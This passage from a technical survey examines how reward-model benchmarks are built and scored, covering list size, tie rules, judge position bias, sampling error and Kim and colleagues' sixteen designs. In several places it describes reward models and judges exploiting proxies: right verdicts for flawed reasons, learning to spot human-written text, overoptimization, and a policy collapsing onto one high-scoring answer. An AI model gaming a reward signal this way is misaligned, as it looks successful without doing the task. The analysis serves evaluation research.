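Testing with pairs or lists can change which model looks better. On harmlessness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores slightly higher than Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B on pairs but more than eight points lower on lists. Across all models, the rankings from pairs and lists correlated at 0.93 for helpfulness but only 0.65 for harmlessness.

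Two judges from Skywork, trained to critique answers, have the same harmlessness accuracy on lists as on pairs, 57.8% for the smaller one and 61.4% for the larger. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a sign that generative models are promising. But lists are harder for every other model, and two exact matches to a tenth of a percentage point look more like a reporting error than an effect of the format.

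On a sample of RMB pairs, human annotators agreed with GPT-4's labels 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness. Claude's pairwise accuracy on helpfulness was higher than 75.4%, so it may share some preferences with GPT-4 that people don't.

RMB also provides a small test of the shared-score formula. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that generates many possible scores for each answer and averages them. They tested it on RMB lists of two and three candidates.

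| RMB lists | Two candidates | Three candidates | Prediction from separate tests | Prediction from the shared-score formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80.0% | 68.2% | 64% | 69% |
| Harmlessness | 74.5% | 62.5% | 55% | 61% |

The shared-score formula came within about a point of both results, while the estimate from separate tests was four to seven points too low. These results cover only one reward model and one added distractor, so the formula could still be far off for nine distractors or for a judge that compares answers in pairs.

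### How much of the drop on RewardBench 2 comes from the format

Reward models score 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, which Malik and colleagues present as evidence that the new benchmark is harder. But comparing each correct answer with three wrong ones instead of one could produce a drop of about this size even if the prompts and errors were no more difficult.

The next table applies the normal version of the formula to five reward models that Malik and colleagues trained. The "predicted" column gives each model's accuracy with three distractors, as estimated from its RewardBench score. The last column leaves out the Ties domain.

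| Base model and preference data | RewardBench | Predicted, three distractors | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench 2 without Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Tulu and Skywork data | 88.9% | 76% | 72.6% | 72.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Tulu data | 89.3% | 77% | 69.5% | 69.4% |
| Tulu 3 8B after reinforcement learning, Tulu and Skywork data | 83.7% | 67% | 68.5% | 69.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu data, one pass | 78.8% | 59% | 60.0% | 61.7% |
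| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu data, three passes at a high learning rate | 77.0% | 57% | 49.8% | 53.5% |

The predictions are close for some models and too high for others. The average score of the 14 models that weren't deliberately bad fell from 82.9% on RewardBench to 63.8% on RewardBench 2, where the formula predicts about 66%. So the format alone could account for most of the drop.

An average close to the prediction doesn't prove that the extra wrong answers caused the drop in scores. RewardBench 2 also has new prompts, different domains and wrong answers made in other ways, and some of these changes may have made items easier while others made them harder. Scores in individual domains can also be far from the prediction even when the average is close to it. The first model in the table scored 44.4% on Precise Instruction Following and 90.7% on Focus. RewardBench also mixes very easy items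 with hard ones. When a reward model is almost certain to get some items right and close to guessing on others, extra wrong answers lower its average less than the formula predicts.

The separate rule for Ties also changed some models' averages, lowering the last model's by almost four points and slightly raising the first one's. But Ties can't explain the whole gap, because *Beyond Rubrics* excludes that domain and the judge Qwen3-4B still scored about 25 points lower on RewardBench 2. The formula would predict a drop of about 18 points, but this is only a rough guide here because the judge read all four answers together and chose one instead of scoring them separately.

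Results for a stronger judge suggest that some of the extra loss comes from a lack of guidance on how to judge each domain. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 89.7% on RewardBench and 68.3% on RewardBench 2. The researchers then gave it a written guide for each domain, which a language model had developed from 100 labelled cases. With the guides, it scored 93.8% and 86.8%, so the gap shrank from 21 points to seven, although the number of answers stayed the same. The new RewardBench 2 score is close to the 86% or so that the formula predicts from the new RewardBench score.

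Most of the judge's extra loss therefore seems to have come from lacking information about what RewardBench 2 counts as a correct answer. On Safety, for example, the guide raised the judge's accuracy from 68.0% to 96.4%. But the guides came from the same benchmarks as the test items, so they may have helped the judge match those benchmarks' conventions as well as improving its judgement.

Scoring RewardBench 2 as pairs would show how much the four-answer format lowers accuracy. Classifiers would not need to be run again, because their existing scores already determine how the correct answer compares with each of the three wrong ones. If the normal model is right, the first reward model in the table above would rank about 87% of these pairs correctly, only slightly below its 88.9% on RewardBench. A much lower figure would mean that the new prompts and wrong answers are harder regardless of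 the format.

*Voting with the Graph* (2025) gives a procedure for this kind of scoring on the items outside Ties. A language model compares the chosen answer with each of the three rejected ones, and its score is the share of all comparisons it gets right. To answer the question about format, researchers would have to publish both this score and the ordinary one-against-three accuracy for the same models. Readers also need to check which method a paper uses, since 85% by this method could be less impressive than 75% on the official leaderboard.

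### Reasons for using more distractors

More distractors leave more room for improvement at the top of the scale. Reward models with pairwise accuracies of 90% and 95% are about ten points apart with three distractors and 15 with nine. Models can do so well on a benchmark with only pairs that their remaining failures are mostly due to bad labels, and developers then can't use it to tell which new model is better.

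In RMB, models' scores were more spread out on lists than on pairs, with a standard deviation of 12.1 points against 7.6 for helpfulness and 13.2 against 6.9 for harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues conclude that lists separate models better, but some of the extra spread is just arithmetic, because the formula widens the differences between most reward models that are useful. Random variation in the scores also grows as accuracy falls from 90% towards 50%, so a gap between models that is twice as wide isn't twice as reliable.

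Longer lists also make a reward model less likely to pick the correct answer by chance. This is most useful in difficult domains, where many scores are close to the chance level. The extra wrong answers can also test the model on several different mistakes in the same prompt, provided they don't all repeat one error as in the triangle problem.

Another argument for lists is that they resemble best-of-N sampling. Zhou and colleagues tested this by having classifiers choose from five sampled answers and comparing the resulting rankings with those from the benchmark. Accuracy on lists generally predicted these rankings better than accuracy on pairs did.

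One-against-three items only loosely resemble best-of-four sampling, which usually doesn't produce exactly one correct answer. If a policy is right half the time, four samples contain two correct answers on average, and the reward model succeeds if it ranks either one first. Under the normal model, a reward model with 90% pairwise accuracy would pick a correct answer about 94% of the time when two of the four answers are correct, compared with 78% when only one is. One-against-three items better imitate prompts on which the policy usually fails. If the policy succeeds only once in ten attempts, nine wrong answers may be more realistic than three.

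### Reasons for using fewer

Every extra wrong answer costs money to produce and check. A test builder who can afford to verify 4,000 answers can make 2,000 pairs, 1,000 items with three wrong answers each, or 400 items with nine. Using more wrong answers per item therefore means covering fewer prompts. A later comparison of ways to spend a fixed budget is relevant to this choice.

Classifiers are quick to test. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes for a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters and 30 minutes for one with 70 billion. Judges that compare two answers at a time can require much more computation. *Open Rubric System* (2026) compares the chosen answer with each rejected answer in both orders, because some judges favour whichever answer comes first. This requires six judgements per item, or more than 10,000 for the 1,763 items outside Ties.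 With nine distractors per item, the total would be over 31,000. A judge can avoid these repeated comparisons by reading all the answers at once, but that is a different task from comparing two.

Label errors also affect a larger share of items when the lists are longer, because one mislabelled answer can make the whole item unreliable. If 2% of individual answers are mislabelled and the errors are independent, all the labels are right in 96% of pairs, 92% of items with four answers and 82% of items with ten. When an answer labelled wrong is actually correct, even a perfect reward model may score it above the chosen answer about half the time and fail the item. With subjective labels such as RMB's, each rejected answer adds another comparison on which people might disagree with GPT-4.

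Finding enough wrong answers can be even harder. Suppose a language model answers a question correctly 90% of the time and the benchmark's builder samples ten answers. The chance that at least one is wrong is about 65%, but the chance that at least three are wrong is only 7%, and nine will practically never be wrong. The builder then has to sample more answers, use weaker models, insert errors deliberately or leave the question out, so requiring more wrong answers changes which questions and errors end up in the benchmark.

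Builders can report accuracy on both pairs and whole items instead of relying on a single figure. *RMGAP* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow different preferences stated in a prompt, reports both, using one chosen answer and three rejected ones per item.

*Cheems* (2025), a guide to building reward models for Chinese, also reports two figures, both based on a partial ranking of several answers to each prompt. The first is the share of pairs that the reward model orders correctly. The second, "exact match", is the share of prompts for which it orders every pair correctly. Exact match can be much stricter than one-against-k accuracy, because the reward model also has to order the weaker answers. Random scores would match a complete ranking of four answers about 4% of the time (1 in 24), but would put the best answer first 25% of the time. The extra strictness helps if the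 reward model has to rank every answer, but it adds little if the system will only use the top one.

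## Scoring the results: ties, judges that write, and sampling error

After a reward model scores the answers, the benchmark's builder needs a rule for turning those scores into one number. When an item has several correct answers, the choice of rule can change which of two reward models ranks higher.

Strict accuracy counts an item as a success only if every correct answer outscores every wrong one. The matrix score is the share of correct-wrong pairs that the reward model puts in the right order. Kim and colleagues used both rules in their designs with three correct and three wrong solutions per problem, and RM-Bench's average over nine comparisons is also a matrix score. When an item has several correct answers, mean reciprocal rank (MRR) can use the position of the highest-scoring correct answer.

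The scores below are invented.

| Problem | Reward model | Three correct answers | Three wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 9, 8, 7 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 2 | A | 8, 2, 1 | 9, 7, 3 |
| 1 | B | 7, 6, 5 | 8, 2, 1 |
| 2 | B | 8, 6, 4 | 9, 3, 2 |

Model A orders all nine pairs correctly on problem 1 but only two of nine on problem 2. Model B orders six of nine correctly on both problems, and on each it scores one wrong answer above all the other answers.

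| Rule | Model A | Model B | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict accuracy | 50% | 0% | 5% |
| Matrix score | 61% | 67% | 50% |
| MRR | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

B has the higher matrix score, while A has the higher strict accuracy and MRR. A system that returned the answer B scored highest of the six would give the user a wrong answer both times.

Strict accuracy can mislead in the opposite direction. If B's misplaced wrong answer came third instead of first, B would return a correct answer to both problems, with an MRR of 1.0 and a matrix score of 89%, but its strict accuracy would still be 0%. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that the rule also affects how well a benchmark predicts training results.

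### Questions with several right answers

RewardBench 2's Ties domain has 102 questions with more than one correct answer. One asks for a color of the rainbow, so it has seven correct answers and many wrong ones. A good reward model should score every correct color above every wrong answer, without strongly preferring one correct color over another.

Malik and colleagues combine two tests into a weighted score. The accuracy test is strict: all the correct answers must outscore all the wrong ones. The margin test requires the gap between correct and wrong answers to be larger than the spread among the correct ones. If $C$ is the set of correct answers and $W$ the set of wrong ones, and the gap runs from the lowest correct score to the highest wrong one, the margin test is

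$$\min_{y\in C} r(x,y)-\max_{y\in W} r(x,y) \;>\; \max_{y\in C} r(x,y)-\min_{y\in C} r(x,y).$$

Suppose a reward model scores red 5.0, green 4.6 and violet 4.0, with the other correct colors in between, and scores the wrong answer "brown" 3.5. It passes the accuracy test because violet outscores brown. It fails the margin test because the gap between violet and brown (0.5) is smaller than the spread from red to violet (1.0). If brown scored 2.0, the gap would be 2.0 and the model would pass both tests.

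The margin matters most in training. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the original scores imply a 73% probability that people prefer red to violet, but only a 62% probability that they prefer violet to brown. A policy trained on these scores would gain more by switching from violet to red than from brown to violet. It could learn to answer "red" every time, which would reduce variety without making the answers more correct.

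A reward model that scores well on other parts of the benchmark can do much worse on Ties. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B scored 96.6% on Focus but 67.4% on Ties. Training data can make a large difference to the Ties score. Among the reward models that Malik and colleagues built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the best trained on Tulu's preference data scored 62.4%, the best trained on Skywork's data scored 56.0%, and the best trained on both scored 87.6%.

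### How to test a generative judge

A generative judge, unlike a classifier, needs instructions, and the tester has to decide how many answers to show it at once. Malik and colleagues tried two methods. In one, the judge reads all four answers and picks the best. In the other, it rates each answer alone from 1 to 10, and the tester uses the ratings as scores.

The four-way comparison is the default, according to the benchmark's instructions as copied on Ecosyste.ms. Ties questions can have more than 20 answers, so judges have to rate those answers one at a time.

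Ratings from 1 to 10 often produce equal scores. If the correct answer shares the top rating, the judge gets 0.5 points for a two-way tie, 0.33 for a three-way tie and 0.25 for a four-way tie. These values equal the average score from breaking the tie at random. A judge that rates every answer 8 therefore scores 25%, the chance level.

How ties are scored can change a judge's measured accuracy substantially. Suppose a judge gives the correct answer the highest rating outright on 40% of items, ties it for highest with one other answer on 30% and with three others on 10%, and is wrong on the rest. With partial credit for ties, its accuracy is 40 + 15 + 2.5 = 57.5%. Under RewardMATH's rule, which counts a tie as a failure, its accuracy is 40%. A classifier's accuracy would barely change, because the scores it gives to answers have many decimal places and are rarely equal.

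Such ties have little effect on the published RewardBench 2 results overall. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling*, a collection of item-level results for 188 models, has partial credit in about 2% of its entries. Removing that credit would lower the average across all models by at most one point, though an individual judge's score could fall by more.

Malik and colleagues score each judge with two methods and report the higher score. They do this because there is no agreed best way to prompt a judge, but it gives judges two attempts and classifiers only one. Taking the higher score would raise a judge's result slightly by chance even if the two methods were equally good. However, some judges may have lost points on Safety because their providers' filters blocked the requests.

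For small judges, the scoring method can matter more than the choice of model. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models with up to 8 billion parameters on the four RewardBench 2 domains other than Safety and Ties. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge | Rates each answer alone | Compares two at a time | Ranks all four |
|---|---|---|---|
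| Qwen3-8B | 32.2% | 24.8% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.5% | 23.2% | 29.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.9% | 27.3% | 30.6% |
| Average of all 13 | 17.3% | 19.7% | 21.0% |

Qwen3-8B was the best of these three judges when it rated each answer separately and the worst when it ranked all four. All three averages are below the 25% expected from guessing, probably more because of the procedure than the judges' ability. Even a judge that always picked the first answer would score 25% if the order was random. Scores below that suggest tied ratings that earned no credit, or verdicts that the program couldn't read, perhaps because the researchers limited every response to 512 tokens.

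The same 13 models averaged 34.5% with a different method. Each model read an answer and guessed the prompt that produced it, and a formula measured how many words the guess shared with the real prompt. Qwen3-4B scored 14.9% when ranking four answers here but averaged 55.8% in *Beyond Rubrics*, where it also saw all four at once. Prompting and output limits may also explain this gap.

### Swapping the order of the answers

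Many judges favor an answer because of its position. Suppose a judge can tell which answer is better in 60% of pairs and picks the first one in the remaining 40%. It scores 100% if the better answer always comes first and 60% if it always comes second. Judging every pair in both orders and averaging the results gives 80%. A stricter rule, which counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders, gives 60%. A classifier gets the same result under all these rules, so the choice between averaging and the stricter rule can decide whether a judge ranks above a classifier.

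*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) averaged accuracy over both orders of the answers in 1,331 pairs of answers to legal questions. The judge Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 86.9%. The best classifier, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored 78.1%, behind 15 judges. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top scorer in the published RewardBench 2 results, scored 70.9%, below the small judge Qwen3-4B at 74.9%.

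Huang and colleagues suggest that classifiers did worse because they had little legal preference data to learn from. For tasks that rules couldn't score, a language model proposed the labels, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which a human annotator agreed. As with GPT-4's labels in RMB, these labels may also have favored judges that share the labelling model's preferences.

Including a reference answer to each question in the prompt also raised the accuracy of five judges by three to eight points. Letting judges reason before giving a verdict had less effect, ranging from a gain of 1.7 points for Qwen3-4B to a loss of 0.9 points for Qwen3-8B.

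### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A judge's written explanation lets researchers check whether a correct verdict rests on a good reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, made this check using HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their preferences. The table shows how often a correct verdict came with a flawed critique.

| Judge | Correct verdicts with a flawed critique |
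|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B | 44.2% |

In one of the paper's examples, a judge compares two explanations of the French Revolution. It writes that both are factually correct and picks one for its structure. The human annotator picked the same answer, but did so because the other contained historical errors.

The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to measure how closely each judge's critique matched the human one. They had tested several measures on 49 critiques they had labelled as sound or flawed. One of the most accurate was an F1 score based on the main arguments extracted from both critiques. It combines the share of the judge's arguments that match the human's with the share of the human's arguments that the judge found. If the human makes two arguments and the judge makes three, with one in common, these shares are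 1/3 and 1/2 and the F1 score is 0.4. With Gemini, this measure agreed with the researchers' labels 92% of the time, compared with 73% when Gemini was asked directly whether a critique was correct.

These figures only estimate how often judges reason badly. With 49 test cases, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. A judge may also find a real fault that the human annotator didn't mention. Gemini's own figure also depends on comparisons that Gemini itself made.

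A benchmark that records only the preferred answer can't detect the problem, because a judge has a 50% chance of being right without any good reason. Suppose a judge reasons soundly on a share $s$ of pairs and effectively guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is $s+(1-s)/2$, and the share of its correct verdicts that come from guessing is

$$\frac{(1-s)/2}{s+(1-s)/2}=\frac{1-s}{1+s}.$$

A judge that reasons soundly on half the pairs and guesses on the rest is right about 75% of the time, and a third of its correct verdicts are lucky guesses. With four answers to choose from instead of two, that share falls to 20%. Guessing rarely works in mathematics when the solver has to produce a number. Wang and colleagues ran a similar check on the MATH-500 problems and found very few correct answers with invalid reasoning.

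Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, tested 19 language models as judges. They measured each judge's rationale consistency, the average share of the reasons in human explanations that the judge also gave. GPT-5 split each human explanation in a HelpSteer3 sample into separate reasons, and each judge listed five reasons for its verdict. Another language model then matched the two lists, using each reason at most once.

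OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one case, a user wanted ads of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Both models chose the same answer as the human expert, who gave four reasons, including that the other answer left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. o3 identified three of the four reasons, while o3-mini identified none and instead cited as strengths the chosen answer's emoji and its heading, which stated that the ads were under 100 characters.

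Even the best models scored only about 0.4. Some of their unmatched reasons may have been valid points that the human left out, so this score doesn't mean that 60% of their reasons were wrong. Some items also had as many as seven human reasons, of which a list of five could match at most 71%. The choice of matching model made little difference to the results.

*EnGRICH* (2026) separates omissions from mistakes. A language model compares a critique with a fixed list of points and marks each point as matched, incorrect or missing. For example, if one point is that answer B gets a multiplication wrong, the model marks it as missing when the critique only calls B less detailed, and as incorrect when the critique says B's calculation is right.

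Training on preference labels alone can make a judge more accurate while its reasons get worse. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained judges that list criteria, compare the answers on each one and then give a verdict. They measured the results against human feedback from HelpSteer3.

| Training | Accuracy of the final verdict | Consistency with human reasons | Accuracy on single criteria |
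|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.8% | 30.2% | 58.6% |
| Rewarded for correct verdicts | 74.9% | 27.4% | 54.3% |
| Also trained on the criteria and the comparisons | 76.7% | 35.3% | 65.8% |

An ordinary benchmark would show only the first column of results, where training on verdicts looks like a clear improvement. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports a similar decline in reasoning. After a judge was trained on verdicts alone, the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%.

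### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only some of the prompts that its builder could have used, and a different selection would give a somewhat different score. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent items, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

RewardBench 2 has 160 Precise Instruction Following items. For a reward model that gets 40% of them right, the 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.4\times0.6/160}\approx 0.076$, or about 8 points, so the interval runs from roughly 32% to 48%. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,000 items. The interval accounts only for error from the choice of items, and wrong labels or an unusual source of prompts could add more.

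Comparing two reward models on the same items is more precise than their separate intervals suggest, because the models tend to get many of the same items right or wrong. Suppose one model gets 74 of the 160 items right and another gets 64, a difference of 6.3 points. If the results came from separate sets of items, the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 points. If they came from the same items, with 20 that only the first model got right and 10 that only the second did, the margin would be about 7 points, which is still too wide to be confident that the first model is better. This calculation requires each model's results on every item, which is a good reason to publish them.

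Average scores have smaller margins of error, but these are still large compared with the gaps near the top of a leaderboard. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B's average of 84.1% has a margin of about 2 points, if the Ties score behaves roughly like an ordinary accuracy. The next-ranked model, LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, scored 82.1%. Scores also vary slightly when the evaluation is repeated. The RewardBench 2 paper lists the same 17 reward models in two tables, and a model's average differs by up to 0.6 points between them.

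### Averaging over domains of different sizes

RewardBench 2's overall score is the plain average of its six domain scores, although the domains range from 102 items (Ties) to 495 (Focus). One Ties item therefore counts almost five times as much as one Focus item. Weighting every item equally reverses the ranking of the judge Gemini 2.5 Pro and the reward model QRM-Gemma-2-27B.

| Domain | Items | Gemini 2.5 Pro | QRM-Gemma-2-27B |
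|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 75.5% | 78.5% |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | 61.9% | 37.2% |
| Math | 183 | 89.8% | 70.0% |
| Safety | 450 | 88.1% | 95.8% |
| Focus | 495 | 80.5% | 95.4% |
| Ties | 102 | 81.1% | 83.2% |
| Average with equal weight per domain | | 79.5% | 76.7% |
| Average with equal weight per item | | 80.4% | 83.0% |

Gemini leads by almost three points when each domain counts equally, because it is much better at following precise instructions and at mathematics. It trails by almost three when each item counts equally, because Safety and Focus make up half the benchmark.

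Weighting domains equally keeps a domain's size from determining its influence on the overall score. Size often depends on how easily the builder could find usable items, and is a poor guide to how much the skill matters. But equal weighting makes the average less precise. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the three smallest domains contain 24% of the items but account for about 90% of the sampling variance in the overall score. Weighting by item would reduce the margin of error from about 2.1 points to 1.4.

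Both averages can also hide a serious weakness. QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores well on both despite failing almost two-thirds of the Precise Instruction Following items. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that pessimistic scores predict training results better than averages do. Someone choosing a reward model for a particular job can weight the domains to suit that job. For a system that must mostly follow formatting rules, Gemini's 25-point lead in Precise Instruction Following matters far more than its position in either average.

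## Comparing sixteen designs on the same reward models

RewardBench and RewardBench 2 differ in their prompts, their wrong answers and the number of answers per item, so comparing their scores can't show which difference mattered. In their 2025 paper, Kim and colleagues tested the same 14 reward models on the same mathematics problems under sixteen benchmark designs, lettered A to P. Many of the designs differ from one another in a single respect. They wanted to find out which designs produce scores that match how well reward models work when used to select answers.

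The problems come from MATH500, a 500-problem subset of the MATH test set. Nine of the reward models are classifiers and five are process reward models. They range from 1.4 billion to 20 billion parameters. Two policies supplied the answers the reward models selected from: MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, which specializes in mathematics, and the general-purpose Llama3-8B-Instruct.

### The degree of overoptimization

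To judge each design, the researchers compared its scores with a measure they defined, the degree of overoptimization, $\gamma$. They defined it because the accuracy of an optimized policy, the obvious alternative, depends on the optimization method and its settings as well as on the reward model.

The policy first wrote 1,024 solutions to each problem. The reward model then picked the highest-scoring solution out of $n$, for values of $n$ up to 1,024, and the researchers recorded the true reward of each pick. In the main version, the true reward is simply whether the final answer is correct. They plotted the average against $x$, the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-N sampling is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. With 1,024 samples the divergence is about 5.93, so $x$ runs from 0 to $k\approx 2.44$. They fitted the curve $x(\alpha-\beta x)$ from Gao and colleagues to the points and calculated

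$$\gamma=\frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}.$$

The paper calls $f$ the curve for the true reward and $g$ the curve for the reward model under test. Its wording is loose, but the appendix plots the true reward of the selected answers. On that reading, $f$ shows the gain in true reward when the true reward is used to select answers, and $g$ shows the gain when the tested reward model is used instead. A $\gamma$ of 0 then means the reward model selects as well as possible, and a $\gamma$ of 1 means it does no better than a random draw. On the Mistral policy's answers, $\gamma$ ranged from 0.416 for Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B to 0.994 for Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b.

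Despite its name, $\gamma$ doesn't distinguish overoptimization from slow improvement. Suppose perfect selection follows $f(x)=x(0.50-0.12x)$, and two reward models follow $x(0.30-0.10x)$ and $x(0.17-0.02x)$. The first raises accuracy by 22.5 points at its peak, but overoptimization then reduces the gain to 14 points as the number of samples grows. The second improves slowly throughout, reaching a gain of 30 points. Both have a $\gamma$ of 0.55.

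The value of $\gamma$ also depends on the maximum number of samples. With a maximum of 16 instead of 1,024, $\gamma$ would be 0.46 for the first reward model and 0.61 for the second, so the one that later declines would look better.

In practice, $\gamma$ added almost no information beyond best-of-N performance. Across the 14 reward models, the published figures give an $r^2$ of 0.99 between $\gamma$ and the accuracy of the Mistral policy's answers under best-of-64 sampling on the same problems. (The statistic $r^2$, the square of the correlation, is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit on the other accounts for.) Best-of-N sampling may also be too mild to produce much overoptimization. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found no rise and fall in the gold reward with up to 256 samples and used reinforcement learning to study that pattern instead.

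The amount of data behind a reward model affects how long its curve keeps rising. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, modelled true rewards as normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. They proved that $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ can't raise the average true reward by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

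where $p$ is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, only more data can raise this limit. The researchers trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, then drew up to 8,192 samples per prompt. The best gold reward grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, as the theory predicts. A reward model trained on little data should therefore fall further behind perfect selection as the number of samples grows, which would raise its $\gamma$.

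Measuring $\gamma$ takes more than 500,000 scores per reward model. A benchmark with six answers to each of 500 problems takes 3,000 scores, so a design that tracks $\gamma$ closely would save much computing.

### Results for the sixteen designs

The last two columns show, for each design, the $r^2$ between the 14 reward models' scores and their $\gamma$, with correctness as the true reward. "Rewritten" means GPT-4o's version of the human solution, and "mixed" means answers from a pool of language models. The rule is either strict accuracy (all or nothing) or the matrix score (credit for each pair).

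| Design | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Rule | Mistral policy | Llama policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Human | 1, GPT-4 base model | Strict | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| B | Human | 1, Gemma2-27B | Strict | 0.117 | 0.102 |
| C | Human | 1, Qwen1.5-7B | Strict | 0.285 | 0.218 |
| D | Human | 1, mixed | Strict | 0.252 | 0.216 |
| E | Rewritten | 1, GPT-4 base model | Strict | 0.179 | 0.117 |
| F | Rewritten | 1, Gemma2-27B | Strict | 0.497 | 0.399 |
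| G | Rewritten | 1, Qwen1.5-7B | Strict | 0.683 | 0.453 |
| H | Rewritten | 1, mixed | Strict | 0.820 | 0.601 |
| I | Rewritten | 3 styles, GPT-4o | Strict | 0.214 | 0.068 |
| J | Rewritten | 3, mixed | Strict | 0.915 | 0.740 |
| K | 3 styles, GPT-4o | 3 styles, GPT-4o | Matrix | 0.408 | 0.318 |
| L | 3 styles, GPT-4o | 3, mixed | Matrix | 0.678 | 0.687 |
| M | Rewritten | 9, mixed | Strict | 0.936 | 0.804 |
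| N | Rewritten | 9, mixed | Matrix | 0.854 | 0.637 |
| O | 3, mixed | 3, mixed | Strict | 0.943 | 0.841 |
| P | 3, mixed | 3, mixed | Matrix | 0.892 | 0.711 |

Scores on design A, RewardBench's mathematics test, barely correlate with $\gamma$. Replacing the human solutions with rewritten ones strengthened the correlation for every source of wrong answers. With one mixed wrong answer per problem, changing from design D to design H raised $r^2$ from 0.252 to 0.820 on the Mistral policy. With the GPT-4 base model's wrong answers, $r^2$ reached only 0.179 after the rewrite. Those wrong answers are unusually long, and rewriting the solutions doesn't fully close the length gap.

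*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found a related problem in a reward model trained on image captions, where the chosen caption was always human and the rejected one always came from a policy. The reward model learned to recognize human writing and scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, where models wrote both answers. Another reward model, trained on the policy's captions and corrupted copies of them, scored 68.9%.

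Taking wrong answers from many models also helped when the chosen answers were rewritten. Kim and colleagues tried Gemma, Qwen, Mixtral-8x7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite each as the only source of wrong answers. These four versions had an $r^2$ between 0.497 and 0.752, compared with 0.820 for the mixture and 0.819 for a second random draw from it. When the chosen answers were human-written, the mixture's $r^2$ of 0.252 was no better than the 0.329 from DeepSeek alone, presumably because the difference between human and model text still dominated the scores.

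A single source of wrong answers can fail because most reward models get similar scores on it. In design F, eight of the nine classifiers scored between 44% and 56% against Gemma's wrong answers, although their values of $\gamma$ differed widely.

Increasing the number of mixed wrong answers from one to three raised $r^2$ from 0.820 to 0.915, but increasing it further to nine raised $r^2$ only to 0.936. More wrong answers probably help because they make the test more like best-of-N sampling.

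The kind of extra answer mattered more than how many there were. Three style variants of one wrong GPT-4o solution gave an $r^2$ of 0.214 (design I), compared with 0.915 for three answers from the mixture (design J). In the problem about making $240k$ a perfect cube, all three variants contain the same mistake with the power of 2 and reach 450. The three answers from the mixture reach 120, 225 and 3, each through a different error. The mixed wrong answers were also almost five times as diverse as the style variants when measured with text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers.

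The comparison between designs I and J doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, because it also changes which models made the errors. The paper describes GPT-4o's wrong answers as artificially incorrect, while the mixture contains natural errors. A fairer test would use three unrelated wrong solutions from GPT-4o.

Design K, which copies the three-by-three grid of RM-Bench, had an $r^2$ of only 0.408. Differences in length between the styles might have caused this, so the researchers also tried comparing only answers in the same style, but $r^2$ fell to 0.340. Replacing the rejected answers with mixed ones raised it to 0.678, and replacing the chosen ones as well raised it to 0.892. RM-Bench can still measure style bias, as intended, even if its average is a poor guide to $\gamma$.

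### How far individual scores move

The next table shows results for eight of the reward models under five of the designs. The last column gives the accuracy of the Mistral policy's answers when the reward model picks the best of 64.

| Reward model | A | E | H | J | M | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 98.7% | 87.8% | 67.5% | 40.2% | 20.5% | 37.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 97.8% | 98.1% | 68.9% | 43.1% | 20.1% | 39.4% |
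| Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b | 95.1% | 20.2% | 50.6% | 21.4% | 7.0% | 26.2% |
| InternLM2-7b-reward | 94.9% | 79.3% | 75.1% | 55.1% | 37.3% | 46.0% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 79.9% | 80.0% | 86.1% | 72.9% | 55.1% | 56.2% |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 66.9% | 98.4% | 42.8% | 17.9% | 5.0% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 66.4% | 65.2% | 88.9% | 74.4% | 59.4% | 52.8% |
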